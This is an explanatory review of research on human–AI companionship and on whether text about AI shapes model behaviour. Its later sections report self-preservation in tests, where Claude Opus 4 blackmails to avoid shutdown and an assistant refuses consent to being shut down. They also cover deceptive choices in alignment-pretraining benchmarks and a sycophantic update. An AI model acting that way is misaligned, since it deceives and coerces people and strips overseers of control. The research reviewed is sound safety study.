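*Living with AI Companions* appears to be the longest study to measure the same users twice. The researchers surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again an average of 362 days later. The standard deviation was 88 days, so the interval was well over a year for some people.

Of the 439 people, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the share who described their chatbot in companion-like terms rose from 52% to 66%. The share who described it as a romantic or intimate partner barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.6%. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, but people who had used them mainly for companionship were not.

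The study mainly found that sustained AI companionship is linked to lower well-being, largely because heavier users spend less time with other people. The effects are small. Initial use one standard deviation more intensive than average was indirectly linked, through continued use, to well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being. At follow-up, each additional standard deviation of use was linked to 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. But the researchers measured this use, time with people and final well-being in the same survey, so the causation could run the other way, with people turning to a chatbot because their social lives have shrunk.

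Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to take the second survey, so if the first average covers all 1,182 people, part of the drop comes from who returned. The study also has no comparison group of people who never used a companion.

Half of the original participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began. Length of use didn't predict who returned for the second survey or who kept using Character.AI, so perhaps 160 of the 331 continuing users had more than two years' experience by then. They may be the best-measured long-term users anywhere, but nobody measured them before they started using it.

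### How much chatbot use is companionship?

Many people who use a companion app would not say that they have a companion. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-time survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 92.9% had had at least one companion-like conversation. The share of users with an AI companion therefore depends heavily on the definition, and a simulation needs a definition before anyone can check it.

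In the same survey, people who named companionship as their main use scored about half a standard deviation lower in well-being than other users. The year-long study, which took initial well-being into account, found much weaker links. Most of the gap probably existed by the time that study began. Earlier chatbot use may have caused it, or unhappy people may have turned to chatbots for company.

Few conversations with general-purpose assistants are for companionship. Anthropic reported in 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with its assistant Claude, and that emotional conversations of all kinds made up 2.9%. In a study that year by OpenAI and academic economists, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role-play. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and usage may have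 changed since.

Other sources make companionship look much more common. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based largely on online forum posts. The article's categories don't exactly match the companies', but the gap between ranking first in what people post and accounting for a few percent of what they do is a clear case of reporting bias. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also cites audits of ChatGPT conversations in which erotic and romantic role-play ranks near the top. That is harder to reconcile with the companies' figures, though a category can rank high and still be small if there are many categories.

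A small share of conversations can still involve many people. *Living with AI Companions* cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

### Grief after an update

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for everyone without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered advances with "let's change the subject".

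De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, examined 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February of that year. Daily posts rose from 24 positive and 23 negative before the update to 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). Their daily number rose twentyfold, more than their share did, because people were also posting far more.

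The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had labeled sad. In 65, the writer explicitly expressed sadness, and in 40, the writer attributed it to losing their Replika.

It is much harder to say how common such grief was. De Freitas and colleagues put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, so about one user in 660 wrote any of the posts. The others may have grieved privately, not minded or not noticed. The data also end in February, and on March 24 the company let longer-standing users return to the old version. Nobody knows how long the grief would have lasted if the change had been permanent, or how many people still felt it a year later.

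The same researchers asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Losing Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. These users came from Replika's own online communities and were imagining the losses. In another of the team's experiments, users of companion apps imagined an update after which their companion was in love with more than 600 other people. The researchers took this idea from *Her*, so the experiment measured how real users react to the plot of a film. Average mourning was 40, compared with 14 among people who imagined that nothing had changed.

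Changes like Replika's update have happened repeatedly. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's companions. Half involved safety or legal requirements, and about a third involved money. In eight of the 30 cases, the company closed an entire service. One of these services was Soulmate. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users about the shutdown, and most experienced it as a real loss, often describing it as a death. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

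For 19 of the cases, Do and colleagues analyzed seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief all increased immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change took away something that had sustained the relationship. The average probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update, because the list included changes less drastic than a shutdown or loss of access only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. Two weeks is too short to show whether people recovered.

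Even so, someone who keeps a companion for years should expect changes of this kind. A person who relied on ChatGPT for company throughout 2025 went through at least three of the listed cases: an April update that made the model excessively flattering, the removal of GPT-4o in August, and a system that rerouted emotional conversations to other models. Real companions mostly change or disappear because of company decisions, whereas the machine in *Her* leaves of its own accord. A simulation that leaves out such decisions would show too little disruption.

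### The deaths of minors and the sale of Character.AI

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, and other families filed their own suits. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the suits, so no trial examined what had caused those deaths.

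In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure, Character.AI said that minors would soon lose the ability to chat freely with its characters. The change was meant to protect young people, but it also ended many of their relationships with chatbots. Do and colleagues note that some of those users found the loss highly distressing.

A year later the company declared bankruptcy, Futurism reported in October 2026 in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will keep running and user data will move to the new owner, except for under-18s' accounts and data.

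The lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a death. Suicide kills roughly 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 each year, so among a million users that age one would expect about 100 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect. An increase to 110 would be a serious harm, but it would not be visible in a handful of court cases, and the trials described above are far too small to detect it.

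Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. These users cannot know what would have happened without it, and users whom the app did not help were less likely to be in the survey. Still, chatbots seem to have rare but serious effects, both good and bad, and news coverage that starts from a death will seldom include the good ones.

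### Changed lives

Some people describe large changes but no disaster. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots and interviewed 13. The interviewees' relationships had lasted 9.9 months on average and 28 months at most. One interviewee had left a religion under the companion's influence, and another reported a better relationship with a spouse. A third called the relationship with the AI "the most healing one that I had until now".

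None of the 13 people had set out to find a partner, and several had first used the chatbot for job applications, work advice or creative writing. Five had human partners, four of whom knew about the AI. One husband had at some point asked for the AI relationship to stop. Later, people put much of their effort into upkeep. They kept documents of shared memories, pruned them when they grew too long, and learned which phrases would bring back a familiar personality after an update.

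When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many interviewees were distressed, but the change rarely ended a relationship. Some moved their companion to another company's model by copying over its memories and instructions. A researcher who counted only breakups or only contented users would miss this outcome.

These accounts show that such changes happen, but not how often. The researchers recruited through companion communities and TikTok, where people with a remarkable story are easiest to find. Six of the 13 interviewees mentioned past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD. People also leave religions and repair marriages without a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group to show whether these people did so more often than others.

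### Who is missing from the studies

*Living with AI Companions* lost 63% of its 1,182 original participants, but the loss is less damaging than it sounds. Most of it came from people leaving Prolific, the paid survey site where the researchers had found them, probably for reasons unrelated to chatbots. By the follow-up, 59.5% of the original participants were inactive on the site and could not be reached. Of the roughly 480 who remained, 439 answered.

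The people who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start than those who did not return, and they were unhappier and more often single. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for crises that nobody recorded. If intense attachments carry most of the risk, the study lost track of many of the people most likely to be harmed.

The study only included people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so it left out those who tried it and gave up within days. Participants also had to have talked to at least three different chatbots, which excluded anyone who had only ever had one companion, the kind of devoted user who is usually the main character in films about AI companions.

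Lee and colleagues received 502 survey responses, many of them spam. One of their warning signs was a claim to have been in a relationship with a chatbot for several years, since few people have used general-purpose chatbots that way for so long. This was a sensible precaution, and they weighed it together with other signs, but it made the people with the longest relationships the most likely to look like fakes.

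Studies of forum posts miss people who don't post. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, warn that Reddit users' views may not represent those of other AI users. People who have lost interest in their companion have little reason to post, and those in a severe crisis may be unable to.

The most serious omission in this research is children. Guingrich and Graziano, Hwang and colleagues, and both Character.AI surveys included only adults, but the best-known lawsuits concern minors. We can infer almost nothing about the risk to a 14-year-old from evidence that companions have little effect on adults who answer paid surveys.

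### How far "mundane" holds

Real outcomes are mundane for most adults over a few weeks, and the average effects measured over a year are also small. This isn't true for a minority of unknown size, and beyond a year it is mostly a guess. No study reports the share of long-term users who go through a painful break, which is the number a forecast would need most.

The most common outcome is probably that people stop using their companion. If a quarter of users quit every year, as in the Character.AI study, 24% would remain after five years. The true share could be higher, because people who have stayed for years may be less likely to leave, or lower, because the study excluded those who quit in the first month. Some of the 108 people who quit in the study may also have moved to another app, and nobody knows how many minded stopping.

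The 120 who stayed would have lived through several updates and perhaps the company's bankruptcy. Researchers know about such people mainly from interviews, forum posts and single cases, such as a woman Wang, Pang and Hui studied after she had spent three years with an AI she made herself. No published study appears to have followed a group of users from their first conversation into a second year.

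## Do stories about AI change what a model expects of AI?

A lopsided record of human-AI relationships can distort a simulation only if models learn from it. Nobody seems to have tested this with text about companionship, but safety researchers have tested whether training a model on text about AI systems that lie, seize power or resist shutdown makes it more likely to do the same. They call such behavior misaligned, meaning that it goes against what developers and users intend, and they call the possibility that such text causes it self-fulfilling misalignment.

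Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who wrote an influential 2025 essay on the subject, called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. The article's best example is Anthropic's Claude 4, which sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research during training, probably because its training data included published transcripts of those experiments. If these research records were the cause, fiction had little to do with the behavior.

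A science fiction writer who commented on the article objected that real and fictional AIs both misbehave because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. If that is right, a model could behave like a character in a story without having learned the behavior from stories. To test whether stories cause the behavior, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same.

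### An experiment with four versions of the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), which is small by current standards. They trained each one on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only what the text contained about AI.

The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary web text, and the filtered model was trained on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models. In these documents an AI faces a high-stakes decision, and it makes the bad choice in one set and the good choice in the other.

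The researchers filtered the text with a blocklist that flagged any page containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", and any page that had both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills". This caught 9.30% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other pages. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, so they also lost items such as a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. Only 32 of the blocklist's 685 terms are names of fictional AIs, so any difference between the filtered and unfiltered models reflects text about AI in general, including technical articles, news and opinion.

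In each of the test's 4,174 questions, the researchers told the model that it was an AI, described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect extends to new situations. They also varied the wording and swapped the order of the options, because small models often favor the first one.

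The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before and after post-training. It includes two extra models, for which the researchers added a tenth as many synthetic documents, and only at the very end of pretraining.

| Text about AI | Main questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
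| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Before post-training, removing text about AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Adding bad examples throughout raised it only to 51%.

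Random guessing would give 50%, so that 51% could come from a model with no preference. On the held-out questions, the same bad examples made no difference. These results alone would make a weak case for self-fulfilling misalignment, but the late additions make it much stronger, because a model cannot reach 74%, or 68% on situations its documents never covered, by guessing. Text about how AIs behave can clearly change how a base model expects an AI to behave, and text that comes late in training seems to have a larger effect.

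### What was left after post-training

All the models then had the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on preferred answers. This shrank the differences without removing them. On the main questions, the gap between the two models with late additions fell from 73 percentage points to about 30. The remaining differences persisted after another 700 million tokens of training on coding and multiple-choice questions.

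Surprisingly, the model with bad examples throughout ended up with 27% misalignment, below the unfiltered model's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to suppress. They cannot explain why this model had already become less misaligned late in pretraining, while it was still getting bad examples. Each model cost roughly $35,000 to train, and they trained only one of each kind, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

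When the bad examples came only at the end, the finished model stayed worse than the unfiltered one, at 46%. The number of bad examples in the training text therefore does not predict how the finished assistant will behave. If the same is true of companionship, counting the failed robot romances in a corpus would not help much in predicting an assistant's forecasts.

### How much of the effect came from fiction

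The synthetic documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. Tice and colleagues did not measure the effect of each type, but they ran a separate experiment with fiction alone, which went badly.

One set of stories consisted of public-domain books rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. It totaled 880 million tokens, more than the synthetic documents in the late additions. Another set had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the synthetic documents did.

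The researchers offer several possible reasons. Most of a novel's words describe scenery, plot and other characters, and only a few describe what the AI does. The synthetic documents also resembled the test questions, and a small model may be unable to apply the lesson of a river adventure to a decision about its successor. The model trained on stories about the virtuous being did choose better than the unfiltered model when told to answer as that being. But its training text had also been filtered with the blocklist, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may not have caused the improvement.

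The effects were also narrow. Documents about AIs in dangerous situations changed the models' choices in those situations but not much else. The base models differed little on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. These results give little reason to assume that stories about killer robots affect what a model predicts about an everyday conversation with a chatbot.

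### Larger models and other kinds of training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One version was trained on 340 million tokens of the good examples from the earlier study, another on 340 million tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

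On the original two-choice questions, the versions ranked as expected, with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared. In chats, the versions with good and bad examples did about equally well on all but two tests, and each did better on one of those. Both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic of AI misbehavior more prominent, whichever choice the AI in them made. When the models worked on tasks as agents, the three versions showed no clear difference.

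Later training can also overturn what documents teach. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. The main model, with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter. The researchers then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

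They then repeated the process but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recite it and endorsed it about as often as before. A researcher who only asked this model how a dispatcher should behave would have misjudged how it would act.

The documents a model is trained on seem to matter most when later training leaves a question open. Li, Wichers and colleagues found in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents. Assistant training presumably contains few examples of relationships with chatbots that last for years. Pretraining text may therefore influence a model's expectations about those relationships more than its answer on whether an AI should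 deceive its developers, which safety training covers directly.

The organization behind the original study has become more cautious. *Announcing Geodesic Research* states that the approach is not a "one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through the post-training that companies use for their products.

### A test that resembles the start of a thriller

Anthropic has studied the same question in its own models. In its best-known test, a model working as an autonomous assistant at an invented company learns that it is about to be shut down and can use blackmail to prevent it. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have never done so in this test.

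*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of that post, proposes that the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it with what an AI in such a story would do. This is the mechanism in the formula for mixing genres, where a prompt that reads like a film premise puts most of the weight on films.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the idea by renaming the AI character in a related scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the character had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. They think that safety training had shaped the character called Claude, and that under another name the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the behavior.

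This could matter for simulations of companionship, because simulated companions usually have invented names. If the explanation is right, a companion called Luna may behave more like a fictional character than the same companion called Claude would. Kutasov and colleagues did not test companions.

Training models on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well significantly reduced misbehavior, although none of the stories was about blackmail. A larger mix, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

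The stories account for only part of that drop. In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the other documents, and misbehavior was 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the documents alone. Many of these stories describe the AI's reasoning and how it stays calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these descriptions are necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would work. The descriptions might explain why their fiction helped when the rewritten novels of Tice and colleagues did not, but the models and tests also differed.

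### Was science fiction the source?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. But The Next Web's article *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presented this guess as a finding.

The experiments measured the effect of adding good stories, so they do not show how the model would have behaved if it had never read bad ones. Good stories could correct a habit that came from other pretraining text, such as news about dangerous AI, essays by safety researchers, or the many thrillers in which people blackmail each other. The blocklist experiment came closest to removing the suspected cause, but it removed fiction and nonfiction together, so it could not isolate the effect of fiction.

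Another explanation is that the safety training had gaps. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model worked alone and used software tools. Filling the gap helped a great deal, without any stories. When the researchers trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, the average rate of misbehavior on three such tests fell from 22% to nearly zero. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

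Both explanations can be true, because a gap in safety training would explain why the model did not behave as Claude normally does, and pretraining would explain what it did instead. Kutasov and colleagues believe both, but they have much better evidence for the gap than for the influence of science fiction.

The problem may also have come from post-training itself. Kutasov and colleagues rejected this explanation because misbehavior in their models declined as training went on. However, *Constitutional midtraining* reports that fine-tuning gave all the models in its experiments a tendency to blackmail, though the tendency was weaker in models first trained on documents about good conduct. If the tendency appeared only after fine-tuning, stories from pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. But fine-tuning may just have made the models capable enough to act out something they had already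 learned.

### Tracing an answer back to a scene with HAL

Another way to look for the source is to start from a model's answer and search for the training passages that made it more likely. Researchers do this with influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a passage appeared in the training data one more time. Retraining a large model for every passage would be far too expensive, so the method estimates the change from the finished model:

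1. For each parameter, compute how much a small increase would raise or lower the probability of the answer.
2. For a training passage, compute which way each parameter would move if the model trained on that passage a little more.
3. Shrink any movement that would make the model worse at predicting the rest of its training data, because the rest of the data would resist it.
4. Multiply the results of steps 1 and 3 for each parameter and add them up. A high total means that the passage pushes the model toward the answer.

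In symbols:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's prediction error on the passage z. The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to each parameter. H is the curvature of the error over all the training data, which means how sharply that error rises when the parameters move.

Suppose a model has only one parameter. If the slope of f is 2, the slope of L is −3 and the curvature is 6, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. If the other data constrained the parameter ten times as strongly, the curvature would be 60 and the influence would be only 0.1.

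*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied an approximation of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user asks an early Anthropic assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines, saying that it enjoys living and learning.

For the largest model, the top-ranked passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the ship's computer, HAL, tells the crew that it enjoys working with humans while they prepare to abandon it. Two other highly ranked passages had no AI in them. In one, a man is dying of thirst in a desert, and in the other, the parts of a chronically ill person's body argue with each other. The model may therefore have learned how to object to being shut down partly from writing about people struggling to stay alive.

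For a much smaller model, the top passages for the same answer were less sensible. They merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution.

The researchers also examined two answers in which the assistant played a power-hungry AI. For the largest model, the most influential training passages were almost all articles about the dangers of advanced AI, so commentary can be as influential as fiction, at least for some answers. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences in the training data, and conclude that it was probably imitating that data at an abstract level.

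The HAL scene is limited evidence that fiction shaped the assistant's answer, for several reasons. The assistant had been fine-tuned, but the researchers calculated influence on a model that had only been pretrained. They could search only part of the training data, so they probably missed passages with even more influence. The method also describes small changes to a finished model and may miss how the model developed its abilities. Finally, influence was spread over many passages, so deleting Clarke's novel would probably have changed the answer very little.

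*Concept Influence* (2026) found that removing the small sets of training examples ranked highest by training data attribution methods changes a model's behavior in predictable ways, so the rankings do identify real causes. It also found that standard influence functions tend to favor passages with similar syntax, while a version based on concepts inside the model finds passages closer in meaning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that the results of any single method may be incomplete, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

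### What happens to the human character?

All of these studies examine how an AI character behaves. The two-choice questions begin with a statement that the model is an AI, and Anthropic's tests record what the AI does to the people around it. A simulation of companionship also has to predict what happens to the person, such as whether she tells her husband, sees less of her friends or gets bored and deletes the app. None of the studies measured such predictions.

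Stories about AI could change a model's expectations of people less than its expectations of AI. Models are trained on text about people in so many situations that a few thousand robot romances may barely change what they predict about people. But the effect could also be just as large, because people who have spent years with an AI companion are unusual, and until recently nearly all of them were fictional.

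In the HAL scene, Dr. Chandra is visibly exhausted as he tells HAL that the crew must leave. He is the scientist closest to HAL, and he had offered to stay on the ship and keep the computer company during the three-year voyage home. Grosse and colleagues estimated how this scene affects an AI's answer about being shut down. No one has yet measured how scenes like it affect what a model predicts for a person in Chandra's position.

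## What do models write when asked for a human-AI love story?

One way to find out what a model expects of the person and the machine in a human-AI love story is to give it the opening and let it write the rest. The literary scholar Nina Beguš (2023) did this in *Experimental narratives*, giving the same openings to language models and to people.

Each opening was two sentences long. In one version, a human creates an artificial human and then falls in love with it. In the other, someone other than the creator falls in love with it. Beguš left out gender, place and time, and gave only one instruction, to continue the story.

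In June 2019, 250 Americans on the task site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote continuations of 150 to 500 words, then answered about 30 questions about their characters, their influences and themselves. Such workers did not yet have access to large language models. In March 2023 Beguš collected 80 continuations from ChatGPT at its default settings, half from GPT-3.5 and half from GPT-4. She added 50 from Meta's Llama 3 70B in May 2024.

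She counted the characters' genders and relationships and ran statistical tests on gender. She interpreted the plots and morals as a literary critic would, and mostly reports those results in words such as "majority" and "overwhelmingly". We therefore know which endings were common but have no rate to compare with real users.

### Happy endings with a moral

The GPT-4 stories all followed the same plot. A brilliant inventor in a faraway, futuristic city builds an artificial human, and love follows. The lovers worry about ethics and about what society will think. After a twist and a resolution, the story closes with a message in favor of love between humans and machines.

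In one example, Dr. Elara Morgan falls in love with her creation, Aria. A stranger who wants the technology threatens to expose their relationship. The couple discover that his organization plans to build an army of obedient humanoids, and they defeat it. The public then sees Aria as a symbol of hope, and the story ends with the claim that "love knows no bounds".

GPT-3.5's stories hardly differed from each other. In most of the 80 stories, the romance stood for social progress, and few of the relationships failed. Llama 3's stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's, although the one Beguš prints at length leaves the characters' fate open.

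This is clearly moralization, but of the uplifting kind. The evidence on dramatization is mixed, because the stories contain many crises but few ruptures. For example, the relationship survives blackmail and a secret robot army, which real users are unlikely to face.

### What people wrote

The human writers wrote about a wider range of themes. Loneliness was a theme in 25 of their stories and grief in 11, and some included violence by or against the machines. In one story, a man has a copy of the woman he lost in a fire. He buys the copy the same clothes and takes her through the same routines, but he knows she isn't the woman he lost.

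Beguš lists ten common endings. In three, the couple live happily ever after, withdraw from society or break up under its disapproval. In four, the machine leaves, malfunctions or kills its creator, or the creator destroys it. In the other three, the human grows through the experience, dies or despairs of ever being loved back. She doesn't say how often each ending occurred. Some of the writers had films in mind, most often *Her* (10 people) and *Ex Machina* (8).

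One man wrote a story about Robert, who stops leaving the house and lives with an android named Sarah. They cook, clean, tend the garden and sit outside in the evenings while he tells her about his past. He knows that she can't love him, which "broke his heart a little". In their eighth year together he dies in his sleep, and Sarah calls the fire department, erases her memories of him and shuts down. His son's family renames her Judith and makes her the nanny.

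Eighty stories are too few to show that a model would never write about years of quiet routine. If one person in 250 writes such a story and the models did so equally often, there would be a 73% chance of finding none among 80. The lack of loneliness is much harder to explain by chance. If loneliness were a theme in 10% of the models' stories, as it is in people's, the chance of finding none in 80 would be about 1 in 4,600. But the count of zero depends on what qualifies as a theme, since one of the inventors in the GPT stories is "a loner".

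The comparison also favors people in one respect, because 250 people wrote the human stories and only two models wrote the GPT stories. 80 stories by any two authors would have a lot in common.

### Do newer models still write this way?

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations behind the models in use now. When Beguš tried GPT-4 again in May 2024, its stories had more dialogue and sometimes took place in real cities such as San Francisco, but most of the earlier habits remained. Nobody appears to have repeated her experiment on newer models, though researchers have compared more recent models with human authors on fiction in general.

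Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model write a prompt that could have produced each one, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about every story, including its own, and its answers agreed well with human readers' answers on a sample of 240.

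| Feature of the story | Five models | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| Main character's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Resolution lies in inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Morally ambivalent main character | 38% | 59% |

Newer models still moralize more than people do, but half of the narrators in human-written stories explained the theme too, so the models are exaggerating a human habit. More than half of the models' stories resolved in some way other than understanding or acceptance, so the near-uniform optimism of 2023 does not hold for fiction in general.

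The models also differ from each other. Claude's plots escalate less than the others' and tend to end quietly, often with an epilogue. Gemini writes the tidiest endings but gives 88% of its stories a bleak and oppressive setting. Two simulations of the same companion users could therefore differ in mood just because they ran on different models.

Smaller studies have found similar patterns. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports that models are more likely than people to bring a character to a definite conclusion, whereas most human stories leave something about the character open. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), short stories by GPT-5.5 scored higher than human ones on coherence (4.6 against about 4.2) but lower on surprise (2.4 against about 2.7). *I, ChatGPT*, an older comparison by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, found more positive emotion in ChatGPT's stories than in those of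 100 students.

These habits can change. *Fabula* (2026) lists moralistic and predictable endings among writers' complaints about language models, but it also describes an experiment in which models given extra training on particular authors' works imitated those authors well enough to succeed in blind tests with expert judges.

Models' stories are still similar to one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected stories that people and ten models wrote in response to 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Raters read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, raters chose the model's story 91% of the time.

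When a person had written the first story, the raters still chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time. There were only 11 such comparisons, but a much larger automated test gave a similar result. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models write something close to the average human story. Any one model-written story may resemble what a person would write, but a collection of them lacks the variety of human authors. A simulation that uses 500 plausible model-written biographies could therefore still represent 500 people poorly.

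### Where did the happy endings come from?

In her later book *Artificial Humanities*, Beguš (2025) writes that fiction often presents humanlike AI as a cautionary tale. If models simply reproduced the fiction in their training data, we would expect many of their robot romances to end badly.

The GPT models' training data certainly included the sources. Beguš gave the models short excerpts from films and books about artificial humans and asked them to fill in a character's hidden name. The models recognized every film and series script she tried, including *Her* and *Ex Machina*. In 10 of the 20 stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the first opening, the artificial human was named Ava, like the robot in *Ex Machina*. Yet few of the GPT stories end as badly as that film.

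Post-training could explain the change. The characters' sexuality also changed, and that is easier to count. Same-sex couples hardly ever feature in traditional versions of the plot. They appeared in 7% of the human stories, none of GPT-3.5's and a quarter of GPT-4's. Beguš told UC Berkeley's Jason Pohl that developers' choices can override the values in training data. If those choices can change gender roles in the stories, they could plausibly change the endings too.

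But an uplifting ending may also come from pretraining on a different genre. Romance novels usually end happily, and "love knows no bounds" would suit one better than *Ex Machina*. Because both GPT models had been through post-training, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it could show whether the happy endings come from pretraining text or from post-training. Researchers would give both the same story openings, collect several hundred continuations from each, and have readers label the endings without knowing which model wrote them. If the base model wrote doomed romances and the assistant wrote happy ones, post-training would be the cause. If both wrote happy ones, the optimism would come from the pretraining text.

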